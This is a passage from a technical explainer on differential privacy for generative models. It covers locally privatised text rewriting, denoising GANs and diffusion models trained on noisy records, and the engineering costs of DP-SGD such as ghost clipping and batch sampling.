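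Later word-level methods are designed to preserve more meaning. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) describes one of them, CusText, which chooses each replacement from a short list of similar words. This makes the text more readable, but an attacker who knows the lists can rule out as the original any word whose list does not contain the replacement.

### Rewriting whole documents

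A language model on the device can instead rewrite the entire message, which lets it change the word order and length. DP-BART does this by adding noise to a compressed representation of the message. DP-Prompt, introduced in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023), prompts a language model to paraphrase the document and randomises the choice of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the device clips the scores to between b₁ and b₂. The device then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

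Changing the document can multiply the weight of a token by at most exp((b₂ − b₁)/T). It can also change the total weight of all tokens by the same factor in the opposite direction. Each token therefore uses up 2(b₂ − b₁)/T, and a paraphrase of n tokens has

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

Suppose the scores span a range of 20 and the paraphrase has 100 tokens. At T = 1, ε is 4,000. To reach ε = 10, the developer would have to set T to 400. The highest-scoring token would then be only 5% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, and the output would be a nearly random list of words.

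Utpala and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase film and business reviews, and the paraphrases completely preserved the reviews' sentiment. An attacker trained on the paraphrases could still identify who wrote them well, scoring only 10% and 24% lower than on the original reviews. The researchers could not clip the scores GPT-3.5 assigns to possible next tokens because they had no access to them. They argue that a guarantee still holds because these scores are always finite, but this gives no useful value of ε. They also acknowledge that sending documents to an outside company's model defeats the purpose of local privacy.

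A model that runs on the device avoids that problem. With clipped scores from Flan-T5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1.75 reduced the attacker's score on film reviews from 0.34 to 0.11, about the level of guessing among ten authors. But the sentiment score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, also about the level of guessing. The developer must also turn off top-k sampling, a common setting that limits the choice to the k highest-scoring tokens. It makes the text more readable but breaks the guarantee, because a token can be in the top k for one document and have zero probability for another.

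DP-BART shows a similarly sharp trade-off. Igamberdiev and Habernal used it to rewrite about 1.9 million Amazon reviews, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on original reviews. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.82 at ε = 250 but only 0.33 at ε = 100, about what it would get by giving every review the same label. On a dataset of drug reviews, the scores were low at every ε. The researchers consider even their lowest usable ε too high for real applications. Later experiments have used similar values. For example, *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) tested DP-BART at ε = 625 and 1,875 and DP-Prompt at 137 and 206.

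Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees*, got readable text at a much smaller ε by weakening the guarantee. Their system, DP-ST, works in four steps:

1. It extracts short statements from the document, each with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "I enjoyed experience".
2. For each statement, it finds the closest of 50,000 to 200,000 clusters of similar statements, which the researchers built from 13.4 million statements on public web pages.
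3. It randomly picks a replacement from that cluster, favouring statements close to the original.
4. A language model turns the replacements into a text, which costs no privacy because of post-processing.

On horror-story excerpts averaging 30 words, the best version of DP-ST scored 0.46 for coherence at a total ε of 3, compared with 0.54 for the original excerpts. DP-BART, DP-Prompt and two word-level methods scored 0.11 or less. An attacker's success rate at identifying the author fell from 83% to 54%. On news articles averaging 575 words, where the total ε was about 288, DP-Prompt produced more coherent text than DP-ST.

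DP-ST's ε guarantee applies only between statements in the same cluster. With 200,000 clusters, the average cluster has just 67 members, so anyone who knows the clusters can often tell roughly what the user said. Worse, DP-ST returns a document unchanged if it finds no statements in it. The researchers warn that this affects short texts in particular, so a messaging app would have to send a blank record instead. The method also discards tone, style and most details, which a generative model might need to learn. DP-ST took 2 to 4 seconds per document on a workstation graphics card, and DP-BART and DP-Prompt took about 2 seconds. Phones would probably be slower.

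The comparison by Li and colleagues shows how little one can learn about these systems from a stated ε. They gave six of the systems a short review that ended by asking readers not to share the writer's name or email address. At a stated ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the review almost word for word, while DP-BART produced an unrelated line that invited readers to share a story. DP-Prompt states its ε per token and DP-BART per text, which explains much of the difference. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt produced random words, DP-BART produced nothing and DP-ST wrote "I am being used by Asos." Attacks can also fail for reasons other than good design. DP-BART became harder to attack when ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, because its decoder more often ignored the input and wrote generic text.

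### Users who send many records

All these values of ε apply to a single record or a part of one. If a device sends k records with separate noise, the user is protected only at kε, because replacing all k records can change the probability of the noisy set by a factor of exp(ε) for each record, or exp(kε) in total.

This is a danger when a user's records share a secret. Suppose a user has a chronic illness, and their device answers a yes/no question about it with every upload, using randomised response at ε = 1. Each answer is true 73% of the time, but the majority of 21 answers is right about 99% of the time.

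With Gaussian noise, more careful accounting gives a smaller total. Under zCDP, 50 records with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of about 8 instead of 50, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The reduction is less useful when each record has a large ε. For 50 records with ε = 35 each, the total falls from 1,750 to about 750, which still gives no meaningful guarantee.

The simplest solution is to limit how many records each user sends, which Ponomareva and colleagues treat as part of preparing the data. The device can send one record chosen at random and give it the whole privacy budget, or split the budget among k records. Splitting the budget rarely reduces the effect of the noise. With Laplace noise and ε/k per record, the noise in an average over all users' records has k times the variance it would have if each user sent one record. With Gaussian noise and careful accounting, the variance is about the same. Sending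 more records can still help if a user's records differ a lot, because the model then trains on more varied data.

The device can also combine a user's records before adding noise. Igamberdiev and Habernal suggest joining all of a person's texts into one document and rewriting it with a single ε. This works only if the format has room for the combined text. A limit of 20 tokens would cut off nearly everything, but a longer format needs more noise. Joining texts does not help with DP-Prompt, because its ε grows with the number of tokens.

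If a record has not changed, the device should reuse its stored noisy version, which adds no privacy loss. New records need a lifetime budget that the device tracks and never resets. An app that allows ε = 1 per day can reach a total of ε = 365 in a year. The budget should cover all of a user's phones and computers, which is difficult without a shared record of past uploads. Such a budget still doesn't account for data about the user on other people's devices. If five friends each upload the same group photo with separate noise, everyone in the picture has a guarantee of only 5ε, including those who uploaded nothing.

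## Training a generative model on privatised records

A GAN or diffusion model trained on noisy photos in the ordinary way learns to generate noisy photos. More records only make it reproduce the noise more accurately. To get clean photos, the developer has to build knowledge of the noise into the training objective.

### Why the clean distribution is recoverable

The server knows exactly how the devices added noise, so it can undo the noise's effect on the population as a whole, just as it can correct a count based on randomised response.

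Suppose a device sends Y = X + N, where X is the clean value and N is independent noise. Their variances add up, so if the noisy values have a variance of 5 and the noise has a variance of 4, the clean values have a variance of 1. To recover the whole distribution, statisticians use the characteristic function φ(t), the average of exp(itX), which gives the strength of a wave-like pattern of frequency t in the distribution. For independent noise,

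φ_Y(t) = φ_X(t) · φ_N(t).

The server estimates φ_Y from the noisy records, calculates φ_N from the known noise distribution, and divides φ_Y by φ_N. This procedure, called deconvolution, works at every frequency where φ_N is not zero. For Laplace and Gaussian noise, φ_N is never zero, so different clean distributions always produce different noisy ones.

Individual records stay hidden, because the local DP guarantee holds however much the server knows about the population.

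Deconvolution removes the noise but not the effects of clipping. It also works only if the noise reaches the server unaltered. If image software forces noisy pixels back into the normal range before saving them, the noise distribution changes and the correction is wrong.

### The entropic optimal transport GAN

Reshetova and colleagues build the correction into a type of GAN that compares generated and training records by optimal transport. A transport plan π pairs generated records x with training records y, using each record in its correct proportion. If c(x, y) is the cost of pairing x with y, the optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost of any plan:

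OT(P_G, P_Y) = min over π of E_π[c(x, y)].

Here P_G is the distribution of generated records and P_Y is the distribution of noisy training records. If the cost is the squared distance, it is zero when P_G equals P_Y, so ordinary training of this kind produces noisy records.

The researchers add the mutual information I_π(x; y), which measures how much one record in a pair reveals about the other:

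S(P_G, P_Y) = min over π of { E_π[c(x, y)] + I_π(x; y) }.

Pairing every noisy record with its own copy is now expensive, because each record in the pair determines the other. Developers already used this addition, known as entropic regularisation, to make optimal transport faster to compute. The new element is a cost that matches the privacy mechanism:

c(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability density with which the device turns x into y. For Laplace noise of scale b, this is the ℓ1 distance divided by b, plus a constant. For Gaussian noise, it is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

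The proof that the best generator produces clean data is short. Let π(y | x) be the distribution of the noisy records that the plan pairs with x. By the definition of mutual information,

E_π[c(x, y)] + I_π(x; y) = E_π[−log p(y | x) + log π(y | x) − log P_Y(y)]

= H(Y) + E_x[KL(π(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))].

H(Y) is the entropy of the noisy records, which does not depend on the generator. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The objective therefore reaches its lowest possible value, H(Y), only if the plan pairs each generated record with noisy records distributed as if a device had privatised it. Such a plan exists only if privatising the generated records would give exactly P_Y. Only the clean distribution meets this condition, because privatising different distributions gives different noisy ones.

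The theorem assumes unlimited noisy records and a generator that can produce the clean distribution. It covers any mechanism that has known probabilities and keeps different distributions distinguishable, including randomised response for categorical data.

A case with one normally distributed number shows why the two terms must balance exactly. If the clean variance is 1 and the Gaussian noise variance is 4, as before, and the mutual information is multiplied by a weight w, the best generator has a variance of 5 − 4w. Without the mutual information term (w = 0), it reproduces the noisy variance of 5. With w = 0.5 it removes half the noise variance, and with w = 1 it gives the correct variance of 1. From w = 1.25 upwards, it produces the same number every time. This shrinkage is an unwanted side effect of entropic regularisation in ordinary training, but here it is used to cancel the noise.

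With a finite number of records, the objective is closely related to maximum likelihood, which selects the distribution that makes the observed noisy records most probable. *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution* (Rigollet and Weed, 2018) proved that the two methods select the same distribution if the set of candidates includes every reweighting of each candidate's possible outcomes. A neural network of fixed size generally does not provide such a set. In an example with two candidate distributions and one noisy observation, the methods select different distributions at least 15% of the time. A relaxed version of the objective, which permits but penalises plans that use generated records in other proportions, always selects the same distribution as maximum likelihood.

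### The training loop and the experiments

Each training step of Reshetova and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw b noisy records from the dataset and generate b artificial ones.
2. Calculate the cost Cᵢⱼ of pairing each generated record i with each noisy record j.
3. Approximate the best plan with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which starts from the matrix exp(−Cᵢⱼ) and alternately rescales its rows and columns so that each adds up to 1/b.
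4. Keep the plan fixed, calculate the gradient of Σ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ with respect to the generator's parameters and update them.

The researchers call the method a GAN, but its training loop has no discriminator. The image experiments used 200 or 400 Sinkhorn iterations per step and batches of 200 to 6,000 records.

The simplest experiment used 400,000 points spread evenly along a half-circle of radius 1, with Laplace or Gaussian noise at a stated ε of 5. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3 in each direction, so the noisy points formed a shapeless cloud. The generator, a small network with two hidden layers, still recovered the half-circle, but it reproduced the cloud when trained without the entropic term. Rectangles and ellipses gave similar results.

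The stated ε is slightly too low. The researchers take the largest ℓ1 distance between two points to be 2, but on a half-circle of radius 1 it is at least 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, so the Laplace noise gives an ε of about 6.

Images needed much weaker privacy guarantees. On the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the researchers generated recognisable but imperfect digits with Laplace noise at ε = 196 and Gaussian noise at ε = 35. They also trained on digits with ε between 25 and 35 after limiting the size of each record. For Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small pictures of clothing, they used Laplace noise with ε from 79 to 224 and Gaussian noise with ε of 25 and 35. At ε = 224, the generated pictures still looked like clothing but were visibly noisy.

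The paper compared the entropic method with three others that also train on the noisy records, including optimal transport without the entropic term and the Sinkhorn divergence. The Sinkhorn divergence includes the term but corrects for the shrinkage it causes, which also removes the denoising effect. In a test on digits with a small generator, the entropic method came closest to the clean data and deteriorated most slowly as the noise increased.

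The third alternative adds the same privacy noise to the generator's output before comparing it with the noisy records. With unlimited data, this also recovers the clean distribution, because the two noisy distributions match only if the clean ones do. AmbientGAN, an older method, uses the same idea with a discriminator (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating Amortized Inference with Diffusion Models for Learning Clean Distribution*). On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 224, this approach produced only noise. In the same comparison on digits, Reshetova and colleagues used Laplace noise of scale 3 and state that ε was 97, but their sensitivity of 1,568 gives ε = 1,568/3 ≈ 523.

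The distance between generated and clean digits fell as the number of training records grew. It was about the same for held-out digits, so the generator did not overfit. But the noise in this test had a standard deviation of only 2, which corresponds to an ε of about 500.

The researchers did not compare their method with DP-SGD, so the experiments do not show how much quality a developer loses by adding the noise on devices. Dockhorn and colleagues' private diffusion model generated useful digits at a central ε of 1, far below any ε in these local image experiments.

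### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The error of an unregularised optimal transport GAN trained on n records of d numbers each can fall as slowly as n^(−2/d), so halving it for 784-pixel images could take 2³⁹² times as many records. Reshetova and colleagues prove that with the entropic term the error falls as 1/√n in any dimension. This faster rate guarantees much less about the generated images than it seems to.

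The main reason is that the theorem bounds the divergence between the noisy training data and the generated records after adding privacy noise to them. Two very different clean distributions can look almost the same with this noise added.

The constants are also huge. For Laplace noise of scale b and values between −D and D, the expected divergence is at most

4 · exp(4dD/b) / √n.

In the half-circle experiment, d = 2, D = 1 and b = 0.4, so the exponential is exp(20) and the bound is about 3 million. But any generator whose output stays in the same range, even an untrained one, has a divergence of at most 2dD/b = 10. For digits with noise of scale 8, the exponential is exp(392), or about 10¹⁷⁰.

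The researchers write the exponent as 4ε. With the sensitivity they use for images, 2dD, it becomes 2ε, which hardly helps at their settings. With 60,000 records, the bound is lower than the automatic limit only if ε is below about 2.5. At such small values the noise makes all clean distributions look similar, so a small divergence is weak evidence of the generator's quality. The bound for Gaussian noise contains an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension, and a factor raised to the power of 983 for a 784-pixel image. The researchers acknowledge the exponential growth and suspect that a better proof could reduce it, since the method worked reasonably well in practice.

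A better proof cannot remove the difficulty of recovering the clean distribution from records with Gaussian noise. *Minimax rates of convergence for Wasserstein deconvolution with supersmooth errors* (Dedecker and Michel, 2013) shows that the worst-case distance between the best possible method's estimate and the clean distribution falls only as 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of records. Halving this error requires raising the number of records to the fourth power, for example from a million to 10²⁴. The result holds in any dimension, even if the noise affects only one direction.

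The characteristic function explains why progress is so slow. Suppose the density of the clean data has a ripple of wavelength L. Gaussian noise multiplies its strength by

exp(−2π²σ²/L²).

If L equals σ, about three billionths of the ripple remain, and detecting it would take about 10¹⁷ records. The chance error with n records is about 1/√n, which hides ripples shorter than roughly 2πσ/√(ln n), or 1.9σ for 60,000 records and still 1.2σ for a trillion.

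This rough limit fits the image results. For one Fashion-MNIST experiment at ε = 25, the researchers clipped the pictures so that no two were more than 40 apart and added noise with σ = 9.17. The shortest detectable ripple is then about 17 long, so the data can reveal broad differences between pictures but few details. At ε = 1, unclipped pictures need σ ≈ 228, and the shortest detectable ripple is about 430 long. No two of those pictures are more than 56 apart, so 60,000 records would reveal little beyond rough averages.

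Laplace noise on a single number is easier to remove than Gaussian noise because its characteristic function falls much more slowly. This advantage largely disappears for patterns that extend over many pixels, because the sum of many independent Laplace variables is nearly Gaussian.

Dedecker and Michel's result covers a very broad class of distributions, and a generator can do better if its design already favours the right kind of output. This probably helped with the half-circle, where the noise was wider than the radius but the small network naturally produces simple, smooth shapes. A developer who relies on this needs other evidence that the output is right, because the noisy records alone are not enough to confirm the fine details the network fills in.

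### Diffusion models trained on noisy images

Researchers in medical and scientific imaging face a similar problem because some instruments can record only noisy images. Several groups have therefore trained diffusion models without clean data, though not for differential privacy.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to estimate the clean image from versions with many different amounts of added noise. If the training images already contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₙ, the trainer can still add more, up to a higher level σₜ, and teach the network to recover the less noisy image. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, use an exact formula to get from there to the clean image:

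clean estimate = (σₜ² · less noisy estimate − σₙ² · current image) / (σₜ² − σₙ²).

For example, let σₙ = 1 and σₜ = 2, and suppose a pixel has the value 3 and the network estimates 2.4 for the less noisy version. The added noise makes up three quarters of the total variance, so the correction of 0.6 is three quarters of the full correction. The full correction is therefore 0.8, which gives a clean estimate of 2.2.

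This method, called ambient diffusion, provides training examples only for noise levels above σₙ, but the model also has to remove the remaining noise to generate a clean image. It can stop at σₙ and output its estimate of the clean image, but this estimate tends to be blurry because it averages over many possible images. A better option is a consistency loss, which requires the estimate at one noise level to equal the average estimate after the model has continued generating to a lower level. With unlimited data and perfect training above σₙ, this recovers the clean distribution. In practice, it made training two to three times slower on twice as many processors.

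Daras and colleagues trained more than 80 models to measure how well this works. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The models trained only on noisy images used the consistency loss.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photos) | CelebA-HQ (30,000 faces) | ImageNet (1.3 million photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
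| All noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% of the images, clean | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Training only on noisy images gave much worse results than training on clean ones, though the gap was smaller on the largest dataset. Adding a small share of clean images closed most of the gap without the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10, training with 1% clean images gave an FID of 3.53. The proposed explanation is that noise destroys texture before overall structure, so a model can learn structure from the noisy images and texture from a few clean ones.

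They also estimated how many noisy images it takes to replace one clean image. It takes between 1.5 and 1.75 at a noise level of 0.2, and at most 1.25 at 0.05. These ratios apply only if at least 10% of the images are clean. Without any clean images, none of the datasets was large enough to match training on clean images.

Their theory suggests that the value of a noisy sample falls steeply as the noise increases. In the theory, the data consists of k distinct points, clean samples have noise of 1, and noisy samples have noise of σ. A noisy sample is worth 1/σ⁴ of a clean one for finding the directions in which the points differ, but only 1/σ^(4k−2) for locating the points precisely. With ten points and σ = 2, these values are one sixteenth and about one in 270 billion.

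A private project would need a source for the clean images. Daras and colleagues took them from the same dataset as the noisy ones. A company could ask volunteers for unprotected photos, but these may differ from other users' photos. It could also apply DP-SGD to the gradients from the clean photos, but their owners would then have to trust the company.

### Reconstructing the data and retraining

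Other methods use expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. They alternate between guessing the clean images with the current model and retraining the model on these guesses. Like the entropic GAN, they fit a distribution of clean images that makes the noisy records probable.

*An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Training Clean Diffusion Models from Corrupted Observations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a diffusion model trained on 50 clean images. At first, this model is so limited that its reconstructions repeat those 50 images regardless of the noisy record, so the researchers give the noisy record more weight. The clean images can come from a different dataset, so a developer could use public ones. But the procedure may settle on a local optimum, and a poor starting point makes this more likely.

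Wang and colleagues' method needs no clean images. They train a second network to reconstruct clean images, while the diffusion model learns from these reconstructions and guides the second network. Training is unstable because both networks start from random parameters and learn from each other's early mistakes. In the denoising experiments, the researchers reset the reconstruction network after 9,000 steps, retrained it, and then retrained the diffusion model.

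In *DiffEM*, Hosseintabar, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to any known type of noise, which would include Laplace noise. They train a diffusion model that takes a noisy record and generates a possible original. In each round, the model reconstructs every record, they add simulated noise to the reconstructions, and the model learns to reverse it. They then train a final diffusion model on the last set of reconstructions. The rounds multiply the computation needed for training, which the researchers consider unavoidable when all the data is noisy.

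Strong privacy would severely weaken all these methods. At ε = 1, the reconstructions would depend mostly on what the model already generates and only slightly on the users' data, so the model would learn little from each round.

### Methods from 2026 and the noise that privacy requires

*Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements* (Kruse, Baldassari and Dokmanić, 2026) extended the consistency approach to several kinds of non-Gaussian noise, such as the random variation in photon counts. The model learns from pairs of independent noisy versions of the same image by predicting one from the other. On CIFAR-10 with simulated photon noise, the FID was 3.98 when a white pixel received about 613 photons on average and 8.19 when it received about 16. Without the consistency loss, these scores were 30.66 and 109.14.

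Using the wrong noise model worsened sample quality. Diffusion models that assumed Gaussian noise had FIDs 11.0 to 17.5 points higher at the two higher photon counts, and more than six times as high at the lowest. This mistake is easier to avoid in privacy projects, because the developer chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

The CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to privatised records than they appear, because the researchers drew new noise for both versions of each photo in each of 2,000 epochs, so the model could train on up to 4,000 noisy versions of every photo. A device that sent that many would exceed its privacy budget many times over. For Gaussian noise, the server can instead split one noisy record into two noisier ones without weakening the privacy guarantee, but this method does not cover Laplace noise.

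The same paper includes a test on fixed, extremely noisy microscope images, which have fewer than one photon per ten pixels. Stopping generation at the noise level of the data gave an FID of 55.7, and the consistency loss improved this to 44.7. But the dataset contained 512 images of each of only four areas of tissue, which is like having hundreds of independently privatised copies of each record.

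The diffusion experiments used far less noise than privacy requires. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values. If each ranges from −1 to 1, the ℓ2 sensitivity is about 111, and the noise standard deviation of 0.2 that Daras and colleagues used corresponds to an ε of about 150,000 at δ = 10⁻⁴. Their noisiest experiment, at 0.4, corresponds to an ε of about 40,000. An ε of 10 would require a standard deviation of about 55, and an ε of 1 about 450. Even if clipping reduced the sensitivity to a tenth, at a large loss of detail, an ε of 10 would still require 27 times the noise of the main experiments.

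At those levels, almost everything that distinguishes one photo from another lies below the noise level of the data, where ambient diffusion has no direct training examples. The model would have to learn those differences through the consistency loss. Kruse and colleagues' bound on the resulting errors grows exponentially with image size and with how far generation continues past the noise level of the data. They have no rule for when to stop generation. In their radar experiments, the generated images varied too little once generation went beyond 16 times the information in a single measurement.

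## How much ordinary training code each approach can keep

DP-SGD changes how a training program selects examples and computes gradients. Software libraries handle most of these changes, but a small mistake can void the privacy guarantee without any visible sign. A program that trains on privatised records can select examples and compute gradients as usual, but it needs a loss that accounts for the noise, and the developer has no clean data to check the results against.

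| Part of the program | DP-SGD | Privatised records |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Must draw every example at random, independently | Ordinary shuffling works |
| Batching | Batch sizes vary, or the program pads and cuts them | No change |
| Model layers | No batch normalisation; unusual layers may need extra code | No change |
| Loss | Must be a sum of separate terms, one per example | May mix examples, but must match the noise |
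| Backward pass | Must clip each example's gradient | No change |
| Optimiser | No change, but it receives noisy gradients | No change |
| Multi-chip code | Clipping and noise must work across chips | No change |
| Tuning | Every trial on private data costs privacy | Unlimited trials, but only noisy data to judge them by |
| Saved checkpoints | Must include the privacy loss so far | No change |
| Debugging | Authorised staff can look at raw data | Nobody at the company can look at clean data |

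### A gradient for every example

Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX normally compute only the total gradient of a batch, because ordinary SGD needs nothing else. A linear layer, for instance, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If aᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, and bᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the example's weight gradient is the outer product bᵢaᵢᵀ, a matrix containing each entry of bᵢ multiplied by each entry of aᵢ. The framework calculates the sum Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ in one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, and never forms the separate terms. DP-SGD, however, has to clip each term before summing.

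The direct solution is to store a separate gradient for each example, which takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of trainable parameters. For a billion parameters at 4 bytes each, a batch of 1,000 would need 4 terabytes. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* gives measurements for a small network with about 16 million parameters. With 32 examples, the backward pass (the step that computes gradients) added 63 MB of memory without privacy and 3,663 MB when the separate gradients were stored.

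A program can process a large batch in small groups to save memory, but this slows it down. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) measured how much more memory and time image classifiers need when trained with Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library for PyTorch. For a transformer with 87 million parameters, a 40 GB GPU could hold 268 examples at once without DP-SGD but only 35 with it. At equal batch sizes, the backward pass took 164 milliseconds without DP-SGD and 681 with it. Training was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower for transformers and 4 to 8 times slower for convolutional networks.

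Ghost clipping avoids storing the gradients. Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, and the length of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths:

‖bᵢaᵢᵀ‖ = ‖aᵢ‖ · ‖bᵢ‖.

For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 2,560 outputs, the program can work from 7,680 numbers per example, which it already has in memory, instead of 13 million. It adds up the squared gradient lengths over all layers and takes the square root to get sᵢ, the length of the example's whole gradient. It then multiplies each example's loss Lᵢ by rᵢ = min(1, C/sᵢ), where C is the clipping threshold, and runs a second, ordinary backward pass on Σ rᵢLᵢ to get the sum of the clipped gradients.

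Text makes this harder because each token contributes its own outer product to the example's gradient. The squared length is then

Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(bₛ · bₜ),

where s and t run over the tokens. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of terms, so for long inputs it can be cheaper to compute the full gradient. A variant called mixed ghost clipping picks the cheaper method for each layer.

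In the tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, ghost clipping raised the number of examples that fit on the GPU from 35 to 257 and roughly halved the slowdown from private training. Book-keeping, a further refinement, avoids the second backward pass by saving intermediate results. It was slightly faster than ghost clipping but could fit only 209 examples.

*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead further with a fused kernel, which combines several operations on the GPU. The kernel computes each gradient, measures it, clips it and adds it to the total in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, without writing the separate gradients to main memory. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-2 large, with one text of 1,024 tokens at a time.

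| Method | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 24.8 | 5,800 |
| Opacus with stored gradients | 39.9 | 2,500 |
| Ghost clipping | 21.7 | 2,700 |
| Book-keeping | 27.3 | 4,000 |
| FlashDP | 24.8 | 5,100 |

FlashDP also reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. But it clips each layer's gradient separately. If a model has 100 layers and it clips each layer's gradient to length C, one example can change the whole gradient by up to 10C, because the squared lengths add up. The developer has to lower the clipping limits or add more noise to compensate.

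For fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a few million added parameters, storing the gradients is the fastest way to run DP-SGD. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* reports speeds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, of which 6.8 million were trainable. Ordinary training processed 18,311 tokens per second, DP-SGD with stored gradients 17,530, and DP-SGD with ghost clipping 11,602.

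All these figures compare the time per example. They leave out the much larger batches that DP-SGD needs, which usually add far more to the total computation.

### Layers and losses that mix examples

Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, subtracts the batch's average from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Each example's output depends on every other example in the batch, so no example has a gradient of its own. Adding one photo to a batch of 1,000 can change all 1,000 clipped gradients. A PyTorch forum thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, puts the resulting sensitivity at the clipping threshold C times the batch size. The thread describes this as probably a gross overestimate, but a privacy proof requires a bound that always holds. The layer also stores running averages of the private data in the model without adding noise.

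Layer normalisation and group normalisation avoid both problems by computing their averages within a single example. Language models and most diffusion models already use one of them. In a GAN, the restriction applies only to the discriminator.

Some losses break the proof in the same way, such as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to match each picture with its own caption and not with the other captions in the batch. An ordinary language-model loss can also break it if the loss is divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, because one long message then reduces the weight of all the others. The developer has to average within each example first. The entropic loss for privatised records also compares all the records in a batch, but this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because those records are already private.

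### Random batches and shuffled ones

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, but many developers have trained on shuffled data cut into equal batches and still reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

Shuffling the data but calculating ε as if batches were Poisson-sampled can greatly understate the privacy loss. In one pass through shuffled data, each example appears exactly once, so an attacker who can rule out every step but one knows when the target appeared. With Poisson sampling, ruling out some steps reveals nothing about the others. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for one pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They found that ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, which is almost the same as if the trainer had read the data in a fixed, known order. At σ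 = 1.3, the figures are 0.031 and 0.26.

Attacks on trained models confirm that the problem is real, at least for small batches. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on shuffled data with a nominal ε of 1. With batches of 100, they showed that the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, they could show only that it was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the stated guarantee. Careless shuffling did worse than this. When the program formed the batches first and then shuffled only their order, the true ε was at least 1, ten times the nominal value of 0.1.

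Shuffling remains popular because Poisson sampling is awkward to program. It requires quick access to any record, which is difficult if the dataset does not fit in memory. Batch sizes also vary, and a batch can be empty. *Arbitrary batch sizes after passing dataloader through privacy engine* describes a PyTorch user who asked for batches of 6 and got 7, 10 and other sizes. JAX has to recompile the program for every new size.

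Truncated Poisson sampling makes every batch the same size. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum somewhat above the expected batch size. The program fills smaller batches up to the maximum with dummy examples that have zero weight. If a batch exceeds the maximum, the program drops some examples at random, and the privacy analysis includes a small correction for this. Models trained this way were about as good as models trained on shuffled data with the same noise.

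Google used this method for VaultGemma. Its random batches contain about half a million sequences and typically vary by only about 720. *VaultGemma* reports that padding made up less than 2% of each batch and that the data loader was about as fast as an ordinary one. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues combined random batches with fixed-size processing in JAX and came within a factor of about 1.2 of ordinary PyTorch training. There is now little reason to shuffle, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale systems still do.

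Programs that split a batch into groups must draw the whole random batch first and then divide it. If they draw several small random batches and add up the gradients, the same example can appear twice and contribute 2C.

### Optimisers and multiple chips

DP-SGD works with any optimiser, but other code that reads raw gradients or losses needs checking, because the noise does not protect those values. An example is code that lowers the learning rate when the loss on private data stops falling.

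Training on several chips is fairly simple if each chip holds a full copy of the model, as in VaultGemma's training. Each chip clips the gradients of its own examples, and the program sums the results and adds the right total amount of noise. Larger models must be split across chips, which complicates ghost clipping. The chips must gather every layer's parameters for the forward pass and again for each of the two backward passes, and each chip then adds noise to its own part of the gradient.

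PyTorch reports that, with this approach, eight 80 GB GPUs could fine-tune nearly all parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 6,442 tokens per second. With a full copy of the model on each GPU, the same job ran out of memory even with one example per GPU. The developers had to freeze the embedding layers because the software could not handle parameters shared by two layers.

DP-SGD can use many GPUs more efficiently than ordinary training. On 80 GPUs, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues got 69% of the ideal speed-up with DP-SGD and 53% without it. DP-SGD spends more time computing between updates, so the network connecting the GPUs is less of a bottleneck.

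### What the libraries provide

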